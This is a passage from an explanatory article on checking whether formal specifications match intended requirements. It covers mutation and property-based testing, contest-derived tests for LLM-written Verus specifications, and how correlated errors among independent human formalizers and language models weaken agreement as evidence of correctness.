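The sanity checker checks which inputs and outputs the postconditions mention. It would flag the weak sorting postcondition, which never mentions the input. In Amazon's library, it found that the postconditions for encryption constrained only some parts of the output. A program that ignored the message and returned a single zero byte as the encrypted text would have passed verification. The library's actual code appeared to be correct.

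The QBFT bugs were harder to notice because they partly cancelled out. The protocol is supposed to work even if some participants are malicious, so its proof relies on a description of what malicious participants can do. Goldweber and colleagues wrote a test in which a malicious participant copies signatures from a received message into a new one, which should be possible but which the description forbade. When they removed this restriction, the safety proof failed. The description also let malicious participants use honest participants' signatures that they had never received, which could violate safety once the restriction was gone.

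The file server program also satisfied a stricter version of its specification, which hinted that the original was too weak. The original would have allowed a server that returned an error for every request to write a file. Finding this bug took one or two hours, including the time to learn how the system worked. Writing a full set of tests for the larger systems took up to several days.

### Breaking the program on purpose

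One way to expose a specification that is too weak is to break the program deliberately and check whether the verifier still accepts it. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) presents a tool that does this for Dafny. The contract in its example has the same weakness as the one GPT-4 wrote for Lahiri, so the program still passes verification if the tool deletes the lines that add elements to the result.

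A mutant, or deliberately altered program, can pass verification because the specification is too weak, because the change had no effect on what the program does, or because the specification leaves that behaviour open on purpose. Amaral and colleagues ran their tool on 794 programs and examined 284 surviving mutants by hand. They found five weak specifications, or about one for every 241 lines of code. Several mutants can expose the same weakness, so more than five of the 284 may have resulted from weak specifications.

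In *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing*, Ji and Xu reduce this work by using a project's existing tests. Suppose a function should add 1 to every number in a list, and its postcondition requires every number in the result to be 1 more than the number in the same position in the input. If their tool, FAST, changes the function so that it drops the last number, the function still passes verification. But it fails an ordinary test that checks that [0,1,2] becomes [1,2,3], so the postcondition probably omits the list's length by mistake. Ji and Xu interpret each combination of results as follows.

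| Verification of the altered program | Tests of the altered program | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| passes | fail | The specification is too weak. |
| passes | pass, and they run the altered code | The specification leaves this behaviour open on purpose. |
| passes | pass, but they don't run the altered code | Unclear, so a person has to check. |
| fails | pass | The tests may be incomplete. |
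| fails | fail | The specification and the tests both caught the change. |

Ji and Xu first tried FAST on the Diem Payment Network, a blockchain payment system. FAST altered the code at 404 places, and 16 of the altered versions still passed verification. Thirteen of these revealed real omissions in the specification, which now covers them. The most serious omission concerned a counter that must increase with every transaction to prevent an attacker from resubmitting an old one. When FAST changed the increase from 1 to 0, the code still passed verification but failed a test.

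The other three surviving mutants were harmless. One replaced "at least" with "more than" in a rule for updating a balance, but both versions gave the same result when the amounts were equal. The remaining two each changed one of two numbers whose product had to be zero. The unchanged number was zero, so the product stayed zero.

The second system was s2n, Amazon's implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. It had 6,772 places to alter, too many to try in every combination, so FAST kept the mutants that came closest to passing verification and altered them further. After 72 hours, FAST had found 348 mutants that passed verification. Ji and Xu examined 22 of these and confirmed 21 blind spots. They had favoured mutants that failed tests, so the share of blind spots among the rest may be lower.

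FAST can also miss weaknesses. Verifiers often need extra annotations in the code, such as a statement of what stays true throughout a loop. If a mutation makes an annotation false, verification fails even when the specification allows the program's new behaviour.

Breaking a program helps to find specifications that are too weak, and trying to verify a program known to be correct helps to find ones that are too strong. In *VeriContest* (2026), a collection of programming problems, every specification comes with a program that a contest website accepted and a proof that it satisfies the specification. This shows that the specification allows at least one right answer for each input it covers. If a problem has several right answers, the specification might still forbid the ones that this program never gives.

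### Random tests of published specifications

Writing tests by hand takes time, but a computer can generate many of them. In property-based testing, a program tries random values in search of one that violates a stated property. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, use this to test specifications written in Lean. Each test starts with an input and the expected output, and software then makes three checks:

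1. The precondition accepts the input.
2. The postcondition accepts the expected output.
3. The postcondition rejects every other output that the software tries. Some of these are random, and others are small changes to the expected output, such as a number increased by one or a list with an element removed.

One of their examples is a program that should return "true" if a list was in order before someone moved some elements from the front to the back. A draft postcondition required the list to have this property *if* the program returned "true". For the list [1,2,3], the software found that the postcondition also accepted "false", so a program that always returned "false" would have satisfied it. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixes this, as it did for Lahiri's arrays.

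Feng and colleagues applied these checks to the reference specifications in VERINA and CLEVER, two benchmarks that test how well language models write verified programs. Within a day on a laptop, the checks found 13 problems in VERINA and 18 in CLEVER. The VERINA checks took nine minutes. Using an AI prover to check whether specifications were equivalent took about eight hours and brought the VERINA total to 16. A May 2026 blog post about the work, Proofs and Intuitions' *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing*, reports that 10% of the specifications were too weak, but the paper lists 34 problems among 350 entries (9.7%), of which 28 (8%) were postconditions that were too weak.

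Many more specifications were faulty than the random tests had shown. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had AI agents compare CLEVER's specifications with ones the agents had written themselves. The comparison revealed errors in 80 of the 161 specifications, and CLEVER's authors reviewed and accepted every finding. Even if all 18 problems from the random tests were among these 80, the tests found less than a quarter of the faulty specifications.

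One common error may explain some of the misses. In 15 specifications, the writer had joined two conditions with "and" instead of "if … then". For example, a postcondition might require that the list is not empty *and* that the result is its largest element. This postcondition rejects every result for an empty list, but only a test with an empty list would reveal that. Successful proofs did not reveal the faults either, as one of the agents wrote programs and proved them correct against 34 of the faulty specifications.

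The third check also assumes that each input has only one right output. If a program may return any position where a number occurs in a list, changing one right answer can produce another. The software would then wrongly report that the specification is too weak.

### Tests from programming contests

Random changes don't always resemble the mistakes people make. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) took more realistic wrong answers from Codeforces, a programming contest website. After a solution passes the official tests there, competitors can try to "hack" it by finding an input on which it fails. If the solution fails on a valid input, its output becomes an example of a wrong answer. Inputs that the website rejects become examples of invalid inputs.

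The benchmark Verus-SpecBench contains 581 problems. For each one, a language model writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. The evaluation uses four kinds of test, which the table illustrates with the simple problem of finding the first position of a number k in an ordered list. Positions count from 0, and the answer is −1 if k doesn't occur.

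| Test | The contract should | Otherwise it is |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input: [10,20,20,20,30], k = 20 | accept the input | too weak, because a program may do anything with this input |
| Invalid input: [3,2,3], k = 2 | reject the input | too strong, because a program must also handle unordered lists |
| Right output: −1 for [10,20,20,20,30], k = 24 | accept the output | too strong |
| Wrong output: 3 for [10,20,20,20,30], k = 20 | reject the output | too weak |

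Verus specifications are not normally executable. For each test, the software first tries to prove that the specification accepts or rejects the example. If neither proof works, it translates the specification into ordinary Rust code and runs it.

| Model | Accepted everything it should | Also rejected everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
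| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

The percentages are shares of the 581 problems. Without the invalid inputs and wrong outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored almost 19 points higher. The models could test their drafts on three sample cases, but these included only valid inputs and right outputs, so a draft that accepted too much would have passed.

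The last three models scored low partly because some of their code didn't compile, so their scores don't show how often they misunderstood a problem. All six models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones would probably do better.

Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification and each input had only one right answer. The model solved 153 of these correctly in Python, so the difficulty of the problems doesn't fully explain the errors. They also asked the model to judge its own specifications, and it approved 49 (26%) of the 191 that compiled but failed at least one test.

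A specification that passes every test may still be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues found that adding tests lowered the measured success rates, though each extra test had less effect as the number grew. The tests include a median of 97 valid inputs per problem but only 12 invalid ones, so they probably miss more faults in how specifications treat invalid inputs than in how they treat valid ones.

### Who knows what is right?

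Contest problems are unusually easy to test because the website can judge any answer, and many people have already tried to break the solutions. Most requirements have nothing similar, but existing tests can help for some software. *FVSpec* (2026) collects thousands of property-based tests that engineers wrote for real projects and uses AI to translate them into Lean. Such a test might check that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original. The test shows what an engineer thought the program should do, although the translation into Lean could be wrong.

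The plant's records could provide tests for the valve requirement. Suppose the engineer finds one record in which the valve opened one step after the pressure rose, {p} {v} {} …, and everyone was satisfied. In another, {} {p} {} …, the valve never opened and a pipe burst. Candidate A is too strong because it forbids the good behaviour, and D is too weak because it allows the accident. B and C pass both tests. To choose between them, the engineer needs a record in which the valve opened at the same step as the pressure rose and then shut, or one in which it opened two steps later.

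Records also have to be long enough. If the record of the accident stopped just after the pressure rose, it would not violate B, because the valve might still have opened later. To establish a violation, someone has to know that the valve never opened.

Generating wrong behaviours automatically is also harder for the valve than for sorting. Almost any change to a correctly sorted list makes it wrong, but a trace in which the valve opens one step later may be just as acceptable as the original. Whether it is acceptable depends on how the engineer understands the requirement, which is what the test was supposed to check.

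Who writes the tests also matters. Feng and colleagues had a language model write both specifications and their test cases. Three of the specifications rejected correct answers in unusual cases, and the tests missed these errors because none covered those cases. Ji and Xu instead rely on code, specifications and tests that ideally come from separate teams. An outside source helped with Philipp's library, whose error appeared only when it exchanged packets with an independent SSH program.

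Goldweber and colleagues were not experts on the systems they tested, so they relied on their own understanding of how each system should behave and then asked its authors to confirm the bugs. An engineer who knows her plant could write better tests. For example, if a valve there once stuck open and drained the vessel, she would know to test for that, even though comparing A, B, C and D would never lead her to it.

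## If two people formalize a requirement independently, what does their agreement show?

The fault in Philipp's SSH library was found only because someone else had written a program from the same standard. Most requirements have no second program to compare with, but a second person can formalize them. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, quotes an 1834 article by Dionysius Lardner, who thought the surest check on a calculation was to have separate people do it, preferably by different methods. Avizienis proposed that people write two formal specifications independently and check them by comparing them.

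For a temporal requirement, the procedure could go like this:

1. The expert and the formalizers agree on a vocabulary, such as p and v for the valve requirement.
2. Two people formalize the requirement without discussing it or seeing each other's work.
3. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, it returns a trace that one allows and the other forbids.
4. The formalizers explain their formulas, and the expert judges the trace.

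As in the round trip, the solver needs both formulas to use the same symbols, so a mistake in defining those symbols affects both formulas. If "shall open" meant a movement from shut to open, two people who had both been given v for the valve's position could write formulas that agree but are wrong. One precaution is to have each person define the symbols independently, and to compare the definitions before comparing the formulas.

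### What a disagreement shows

Suppose one person writes B, G(p → F v), and the other writes C, G(p → X v). The solver might return the trace {p,v} {} {} …, which B allows and C forbids. Once the expert has judged this trace, we know without statistics that at least one of the formulas is wrong.

If the two formulas differ, one person may have made a mistake, or the requirement may support both readings, in which case it needs rewording. Both formulas may also be wrong. An expert who meant "when and only when" would reject both B and C, so the formalizers shouldn't settle the difference between themselves.

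### The arithmetic of agreement

Agreement is weaker evidence because two people can write the same wrong formula. How much weaker depends on where their errors fall.

Suppose each person gets 20% of requirements wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 20% × 20% = 4% of requirements. Now suppose that 25% of the requirements are hard, and that each person gets 80% of the hard ones wrong and none of the rest. Each person is still wrong on 20% overall, but both are wrong on 25% × 80% × 80% = 16%.

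When both are wrong in different ways, the solver exposes the difference. The table assumes that half of the joint errors are identical.

| | Independent errors | Errors only on hard requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Each person is wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Both are wrong | 4% | 16% |
| Both write the same wrong formula | 2% | 8% |
| Both are right | 64% | 76% |
| The formulas agree | 66% | 84% |
| Agreed formulas that are wrong | 3.0% | 9.5% |
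| One person's wrong formulas that the comparison flags | 90% | 60% |
| One person's right formulas that the comparison flags | 20% | 5% |

In both cases, a formula that two people agree on is more likely to be right than a formula by one person alone, which would be wrong 20% of the time. But a team that judged its work by how often the formalizers agreed would prefer the case with 84% agreement to the one with 66%, even though comparing the formulas catches far fewer errors in the 84% case. On the hard requirements, the formulas agree 36% of the time, and eight out of nine of those are wrong.

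Some wording is so hard that most people misread it. In the HanforPL study, at most 17% of answers about the phrase "once R becomes satisfied" were right. Two independent readers with that accuracy would make the same mistake at least 69% of the time and both be right at most 3% of the time.

### Why people who never meet make the same mistakes

Engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s as N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. The most optimistic estimates of its reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently.

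Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain a model by Eckhardt and Lee which casts doubt on that assumption. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program fails on input x, if we pick the program at random from all those that programmers might have written. For any particular x, two programs picked separately fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

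P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average and Var the variance, which measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs. The first term, (E[θ])², is what independence would predict. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So even with no contact at all, programmers will produce joint failures more often than independence predicts.

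The same formula works for requirements. In the case with hard requirements, the average error rate is 0.2 and the variance is 0.12, so the probability that both people get a requirement wrong is 0.2² + 0.12 = 0.16. If we learn that one person got a requirement wrong, it must be a hard one, and the chance that the other person got it wrong too rises from 20% to 80%.

The effect can be much larger when errors are rare. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example with five inputs and four possible programs, in which a random program fails 0.58% of the time. If two random programs failed independently, both would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but in the example they do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often.

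Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programmers who use two different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard with one method tend to be hard with the other, and negative if they tend to be easy with the other. Suppose a quarter of the requirements involve timing, a quarter involve exceptions, and none involve both. If one formalizer gets 80% of the timing requirements wrong, the other gets 80% of the exception requirements wrong, and neither makes any other errors, then each errs on 20% of all requirements, but they never err on the same one.

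This is a good reason to choose formalizers who differ in training or notation, but not to assume that their errors will cancel. Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They also point out that a second method can be so much less reliable that two people using different methods do worse than two people using the better one.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

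The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

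The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. All the shared faults found in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so local teaching doesn't explain them.

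Knight and Leveson needed the reference program because agreement can't reveal a shared error. Researchers in two earlier experiments had treated results as correct whenever two versions agreed, so they could not have noticed shared errors, which matter most here.

Avizienis and several of his former students argued that the programming process had been too casual, and that a stricter one would have removed most of the faults. In their later experiment with six programs, they found one identical pair among 82 faults before acceptance testing and one more afterwards. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that different faults can also make programs fail on the same input, and that their critics had never tested for independence. A NASA group tested 20 programs developed with a process much like the critics' own, and also rejected independence.

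Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, raises a different objection, that the problem they chose contains many "or" operations. If a program computes "x or y or z" and gets x wrong, the error affects the result only when y and z are both false. Two programs with unrelated errors therefore tend to fail on the same inputs, those where y and z are false. Bishop estimates that this could make joint failures ten or a hundred times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently, so the problem may be close to a worst case.

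Comparing formulas with a solver avoids this difficulty, because the solver considers every trace and so detects a difference in meaning even when the errors are usually hidden. The relevant measure for formalization is therefore how often people make the *same* mistake, and joint failure rates overstate it.

Separate versions still helped. By Knight and Leveson's figures, a majority vote among three of their programs failed 0.004% of the time on average, compared with 0.07% for a single program. But Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

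### Slips and shared mistakes

A second person probably helps remove slips, because two people seldom make the same slip in the same place. In the 27 programs, for example, one programmer typed y[i] where y[j] belonged, and another forgot to set a function's result in one case.

Other faults came from reasoning that seemed sound. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for only one of the two possible angles, 0° and 180°. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may remove slips more readily than shared misconceptions, which would then make up a larger share of the remaining faults.

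They judged that none of the shared faults came from the specification, which they had corrected after problems in an earlier experiment. Requirements are seldom in such good condition. In a German experiment on reactor software that Bishop reviews, 12 of 104 faults came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed 84 of the 92 other faults but only 2 of those 12, so 10 of the 18 remaining faults came from the specification. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes a similar pattern in 20 programs. Seven similar faults each appeared in more than one program, and ambiguities in the specification had caused the only two that were difficult.

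Ambiguity doesn't always lead people to the same mistake, though. In another experiment that Bishop describes, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs to shut down a reactor. Comparing the programs revealed seven faults, all of which came from omissions or ambiguities in the requirements. Five of the faults each appeared in only one program, and the other two each appeared in two. Every fault produced a disagreement among the three programs, but a comparison of only two programs would have missed a shared fault if both contained it.

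Using several notations doesn't by itself make formalizations independent. In 1983, Kelly and Avizienis reported an experiment with 18 programs and three specifications of one problem, one each in the formal language OBJ, a semi-formal design language and English. Programs failed on 27% of the 100 test inputs on average, and groups of three failed on 20%. The inputs may have been deliberately difficult, so these rates aren't comparable with those of the 27 programs. The researchers found 21 related faults. Knight and Leveson note that one person had written all three specifications, so the independence was "syntactic only". Any misunderstanding that person had of the problem could have appeared in all three.

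### Encoding the law

Laws resemble requirements more closely than a carefully corrected specification does, because lawmakers write them for human readers. For the paper *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Hartzog, Conti, Shay and Nelson had programmers automate the enforcement of a speed limit. According to a blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, 52 programmers worked on the task without collaborating. The number of tickets varied between programs, even though the speeds and limits were exact numbers.

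Programmers who formalize the same speed limit can count different numbers of offences, partly because the law doesn't say how to count them when a sensor measures speed continuously. If a car speeds for ten minutes and the sensor takes a reading every second, one programmer might count 600 offences and another might count one, though both have correctly understood "faster than the limit". Comparing their programs would expose a question that lawmakers never had to answer, since a police officer stops a driver once. But in the experiment described in Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), different groups received different instructions, so the variation in their results doesn't measure how often independent readers disagree.

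Independent teams can also err in the same direction. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to turn part of the US bankruptcy code into a program that tells people how the law applies to them. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer science students, and six paired a computer science student with a law student. Most of the programs gave incorrect advice, and they tended to make the law stricter than it is. The participants didn't notice the errors.

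Adding a law student did not solve the problem, because the two often failed to communicate. Escher and colleagues attribute this to training, because computer scientists tend to apply rules exactly as written, while lawyers also consider the rules' purpose and context. If two people who read rules literally formalized the same law separately, they might well produce matching formulas that are both too strong. A lawyer and a programmer working separately would be more likely to disagree, and in this case that would be more useful than working together and agreeing early.

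### Two readers and the person who wrote the sentence

The survey by Fischbach and colleagues lets us estimate how often two people would interpret an ambiguous sentence the same way. Of the 104 people who answered about its sentence with "when", 43 chose the next step, 34 the same moment and 19 some later point, while eight chose none of these. Two of these people picked at random would give the same answer 31% of the time, so comparing their answers would expose the ambiguity in more than two thirds of cases.

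If we pick a third person to stand for the expert who wrote the requirement, that person shares the two formalizers' reading only 34% of the time when the formalizers agree. So about two thirds of the agreed formulas for this sentence would have the wrong timing, even though nobody had made a mistake. An expert's colleagues may do better than strangers, but only because they know things about the plant and its conventions that aren't in the sentence.

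Clearer words help. For one sentence with "while", 84 of the 104 people chose the same moment. Two readers would agree about two thirds of the time, and when they did, a randomly chosen expert would share their reading in nearly 80% of cases. But if the expert were one of the 20 who read the sentence differently, two people would still usually agree on a formula that doesn't match what the expert meant.

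People disagreed even when the subject was familiar. Four of the sentences described an automatic car door, which the researchers assumed everyone would understand, and four came from aerospace documents. For the car door, 54.3% of answers treated the condition as both necessary and sufficient, and 45% treated it as only sufficient. For the aerospace sentences, 53.1% treated it as only sufficient.

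This division could help with the valve, because two formalizers who read "when" differently might expose the question that candidates A to D all miss, whether the valve may be open at normal pressure. They may expose it less often than the survey suggests, because the survey asked people directly what happens if the condition doesn't occur, while someone who writes G(p → v) may not have thought about it. Fischbach and colleagues recommend asking explicitly about this negative case, and both formalizers could answer in words before anyone compares their formulas.

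### Choosing and separating the formalizers

Adding a third formalizer makes an ambiguity more likely to show up as a disagreement. For the "when" sentence, the chance that everyone chooses the same timing falls from 31% with two people to 11% with three. It also helps if the formalizers do different jobs. In the survey, people who implement requirements rarely chose the next-step timing, while people who maintain or verify them chose the three timings about equally often.

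With three formulas, a majority vote like the ones N-version systems use may only select the more common reading. Voting suits an aircraft in flight, which needs an answer immediately, but a formalization can wait for the expert. A better model is a Swedish railway system that Knight and Leveson mention, in which two programs control the signals and any difference between them turns the lights red.

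Keeping people apart has a drawback, because formalizers who are not allowed to ask questions will have to guess. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because this would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is itself an important defence against errors in requirements.

As a compromise, Avizienis's rules bar teams from talking to each other but let them send written questions to a coordinator, who replies to one team or to all of them. Bishop reports that teams in the NASA experiment asked about 150 questions each, compared with 11 each in a later project, so the number of questions gives some idea of how clear a specification is. If only one of two formalizers asks whether the valve may open late, the other has probably assumed an answer. The expert's reply settles that point more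 reliably than agreement between the two formalizers could.

Two formalizers cost roughly twice as much as one, so a project might use two only for its most dangerous requirements. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes that language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper and people have begun experimenting with large numbers of versions. Language models can produce extra formulas just as cheaply, but models trained on similar text may also share mistakes.

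## Does agreement between language models show that a formalization is right?

A language model can formalize a requirement thirty times in a few minutes. Formulas that look different can mean the same thing, so a solver groups the equivalent ones, and a program accepts the largest group. Researchers call this plurality voting. It needs no expert and works well if wrong formulas are scattered among many small groups, but a model that misreads a requirement once will often misread it the same way again.

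### A vote for the wrong formula

Dai and colleagues give an example from HumanEval, a collection of small programming tasks. The task is to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is none. Positions count from 0, so the answer for [6,0,1,2,3] is 1. They had the language model Qwen3.6-Flash write 30 formal specifications of this task. The most common one, which appeared eight times, allowed the result to be either the right position or −1, whatever the list contained. The right one appeared five times. Voting therefore chose a specification that is too weak, since a program that always returns −1 satisfies it.

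Taking more samples would not help. If the model writes the wrong specification 27% of the time and the right one 17% of the time, a larger sample only makes the wrong one more likely to outnumber the right one.

Eight votes out of 30 is a narrow win, so a cautious team might accept a formula only when nearly all the samples agree. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested how reliable such agreement is on graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4.1 answered each question 50 times. At least 40 of the 50 answers agreed on 77% of the questions, and the most common answer was wrong on 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often, but was wrong only 36% of the time when it did. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones would make fewer errors, but the comparison shows that a more consistent model isn't always more accurate.

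### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Using models from several companies may not solve the problem, because they can make the same errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that errors become more alike as models improve.

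More recent results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

Two models should make the same mistake by chance less often when formalizing a requirement than when answering a multiple-choice question, because a requirement can be formalized wrongly in countless ways. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, and one of them may be especially tempting. Dai and colleagues measured how often wrong specifications are equivalent, though only among samples from the same model. Two wrong specifications of the same task matched 25% of the time on HumanEval and 10% of the time on LiveCodeBench, whose harder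 tasks come from programming contests.

Adding more models also gives less protection against errors than pairwise failure rates suggest. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), more than twice the 2.3% predicted from how often pairs of models failed together. If their wrong answers differed, comparing them would have shown that some were wrong, but no vote could have found the right answer.

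In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's missile experiment with AI agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. On a million further inputs, 27 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. There were 158 pairs in which the programs came from different agents and both had failures. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

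The most common fault was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. Agents made this mistake in Pascal, Python and Rust, so changing the programming language did not correct the misunderstanding.

Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131. However, one bad program caused more than half of the individual failures, and any two good programs can outvote it. The share with no failures rose less, from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups of three.

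Choosing accurate models may matter more than choosing unrelated ones. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied 15 models' judgments of whether claims were true, using probes, which are simple classifiers that extract a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed, at 8.9% for different families and 9.8% for the same family. With another kind of probe, that share was slightly higher for different families (8.9% against 8.4%).

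Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. Lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces that share to 4.2%.

### Writing the formula in two notations

Dai and colleagues try to make one model's attempts less alike by changing the notation it writes in. They call their notations contrapuntal languages, after musical counterpoint, in which independent melodies fit together. The method has five steps:

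1. The model writes ten specifications of the task in ordinary logic.
2. A program cuts each specification into fragments, which become the building blocks of a new notation.
3. The program makes two such notations. It chooses the cuts so that both can express all ten specifications, but none of the ten has the same tree shape in both.
4. The model formalizes the task ten times in each notation, starting from the original description.
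5. The program accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one in the other notation.

A formula's tree structure shows how its parts are nested. The faulty specification from the list task could be divided as follows, where r is the result and a "drop" is a position where the number is smaller than the one before it.

| Notation | Building blocks | Tree shape |
|---|---|---|
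| One | "r = −1 or …"; "r is a drop and …"; "no drop comes after r" | three blocks in a chain |
| The other | "r = −1 or …"; "… and …"; "r is a drop"; "no drop comes after r" | four blocks, with a fork at "and" |

The model can't reuse a formula's structure from one notation when it writes in the other, but it can reuse correct parts of wrong specifications. In the list task, the wrong specifications already contained the main parts of the right one, and the method accepted the right specification.

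Dai and colleagues tested the method on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, and on LiveCodeBench. They used GPT-5.4 mini, and Qwen3.6-Flash with and without extended reasoning. They counted a specification as right if it accepted the output of a correct program in every test and rejected a wrong output from every buggy version of the program. Tests that the solver could not decide counted against the specification.

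| Method | HumanEval+: tasks with an accepted specification | HumanEval+: accepted specifications that were right | LiveCodeBench: tasks with an accepted specification | LiveCodeBench: accepted specifications that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality voting | 73% | 33% | 49% | 20% |
| Round trip through English | 65% | 37% | 52% | 18% |
| Contrapuntal languages | 30% | 51% | 9% | 47% |

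The shares of correct specifications are averages, first over tasks and then over the three model settings. The advantage was smaller when every accepted specification counted equally, instead of every task. The share was then 12.0% higher than with the best alternative on HumanEval+ and 42.9% higher on LiveCodeBench, in relative terms.

On 100 HumanEval+ tasks, plurality voting would produce roughly 24 right specifications and 49 that fail a test, while contrapuntal languages would produce about 15 of each. The second result is usually better for verification, because having no specification is safer than having a wrong one. The low number of accepted tasks is partly unavoidable, because the model's first ten attempts included a right specification for only 39% of HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of LiveCodeBench tasks.

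Still, about half of the specifications that passed this demanding test of agreement were not shown to be right. Most of these probably forbade a right output or contained something the solver could not decide, rather than simply being too weak. Among accepted specifications that allowed the right outputs, those from contrapuntal languages caught 98.6% of the buggy programs for HumanEval+ and 96.2% for LiveCodeBench, compared with 92.8% and 78.3% for the best alternative.

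Merely using two notations works less well. In one variation, Dai and colleagues split the initial specifications into two random halves and built a notation from each, without controlling the tree shapes. The share of correct specifications fell by 15% in relative terms, or by 34.5% when every task counted equally. On the list task, one notation led to no correct specifications, and both led to the same wrong one, which the program accepted.

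Even with controlled shapes, using two notations only partly prevented matching errors. The share of wrong pairs that were equivalent fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on HumanEval+ and from 10.1% to 5.7% on LiveCodeBench. The drop on HumanEval+ is small, so some of the improvement there probably comes from reusing fragments, or from accepting nothing when the attempts don't match. Most of the wrongly accepted specifications came from tasks where no initial attempt was right.

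A new notation can help when a model interprets a requirement correctly but formalizes it badly, but it is less likely to correct a misreading. A model that always takes "the valve shall open" to mean "the valve is open at that moment" would write candidate A in both notations, and the solver would prove the two versions equivalent.

Sometimes the notations lead to different readings. Another HumanEval task asks whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, occurs inside another word. The description doesn't cover the case where the word to look for is empty. Of 22 valid specifications in ordinary logic, 13 required the answer "true" for this case and only two belonged to the group that required "false". Voting would have selected "true" without anyone noticing the gap in the description. In one of the new notations, eight of ten specifications required "false", while in the other all ten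 required "true". This shows that ten specifications in one notation can agree on a case that the description leaves open and that only the person who wrote the requirement can settle. The researchers found this example while looking through the results by hand, so it doesn't show how often the method exposes ambiguity.

### Two agents read clinical trials

Agreement is evidence only if the two sides had a chance to disagree. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* shows how easily a project can lose that chance. In its experiments, one agent, the Specifier, turns the entry criteria of a clinical trial, such as a minimum age, into a Dafny predicate that is true of eligible patients. Another agent, the Implementer, writes a program that decides who is eligible. Dafny then checks whether the program and the predicate always give the same answer.

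In an early version, neither agent read the criteria. Both received the same list of facts that software had extracted from the text, so they had no chance to interpret the criteria differently. The check still succeeded at the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents, and the predicates passed a mutation test with no failures.

In the main experiment, each agent read the original text of 96 trial documents and extracted the numerical conditions itself. The Implementer saw the names and types of the Specifier's variables but not its thresholds.

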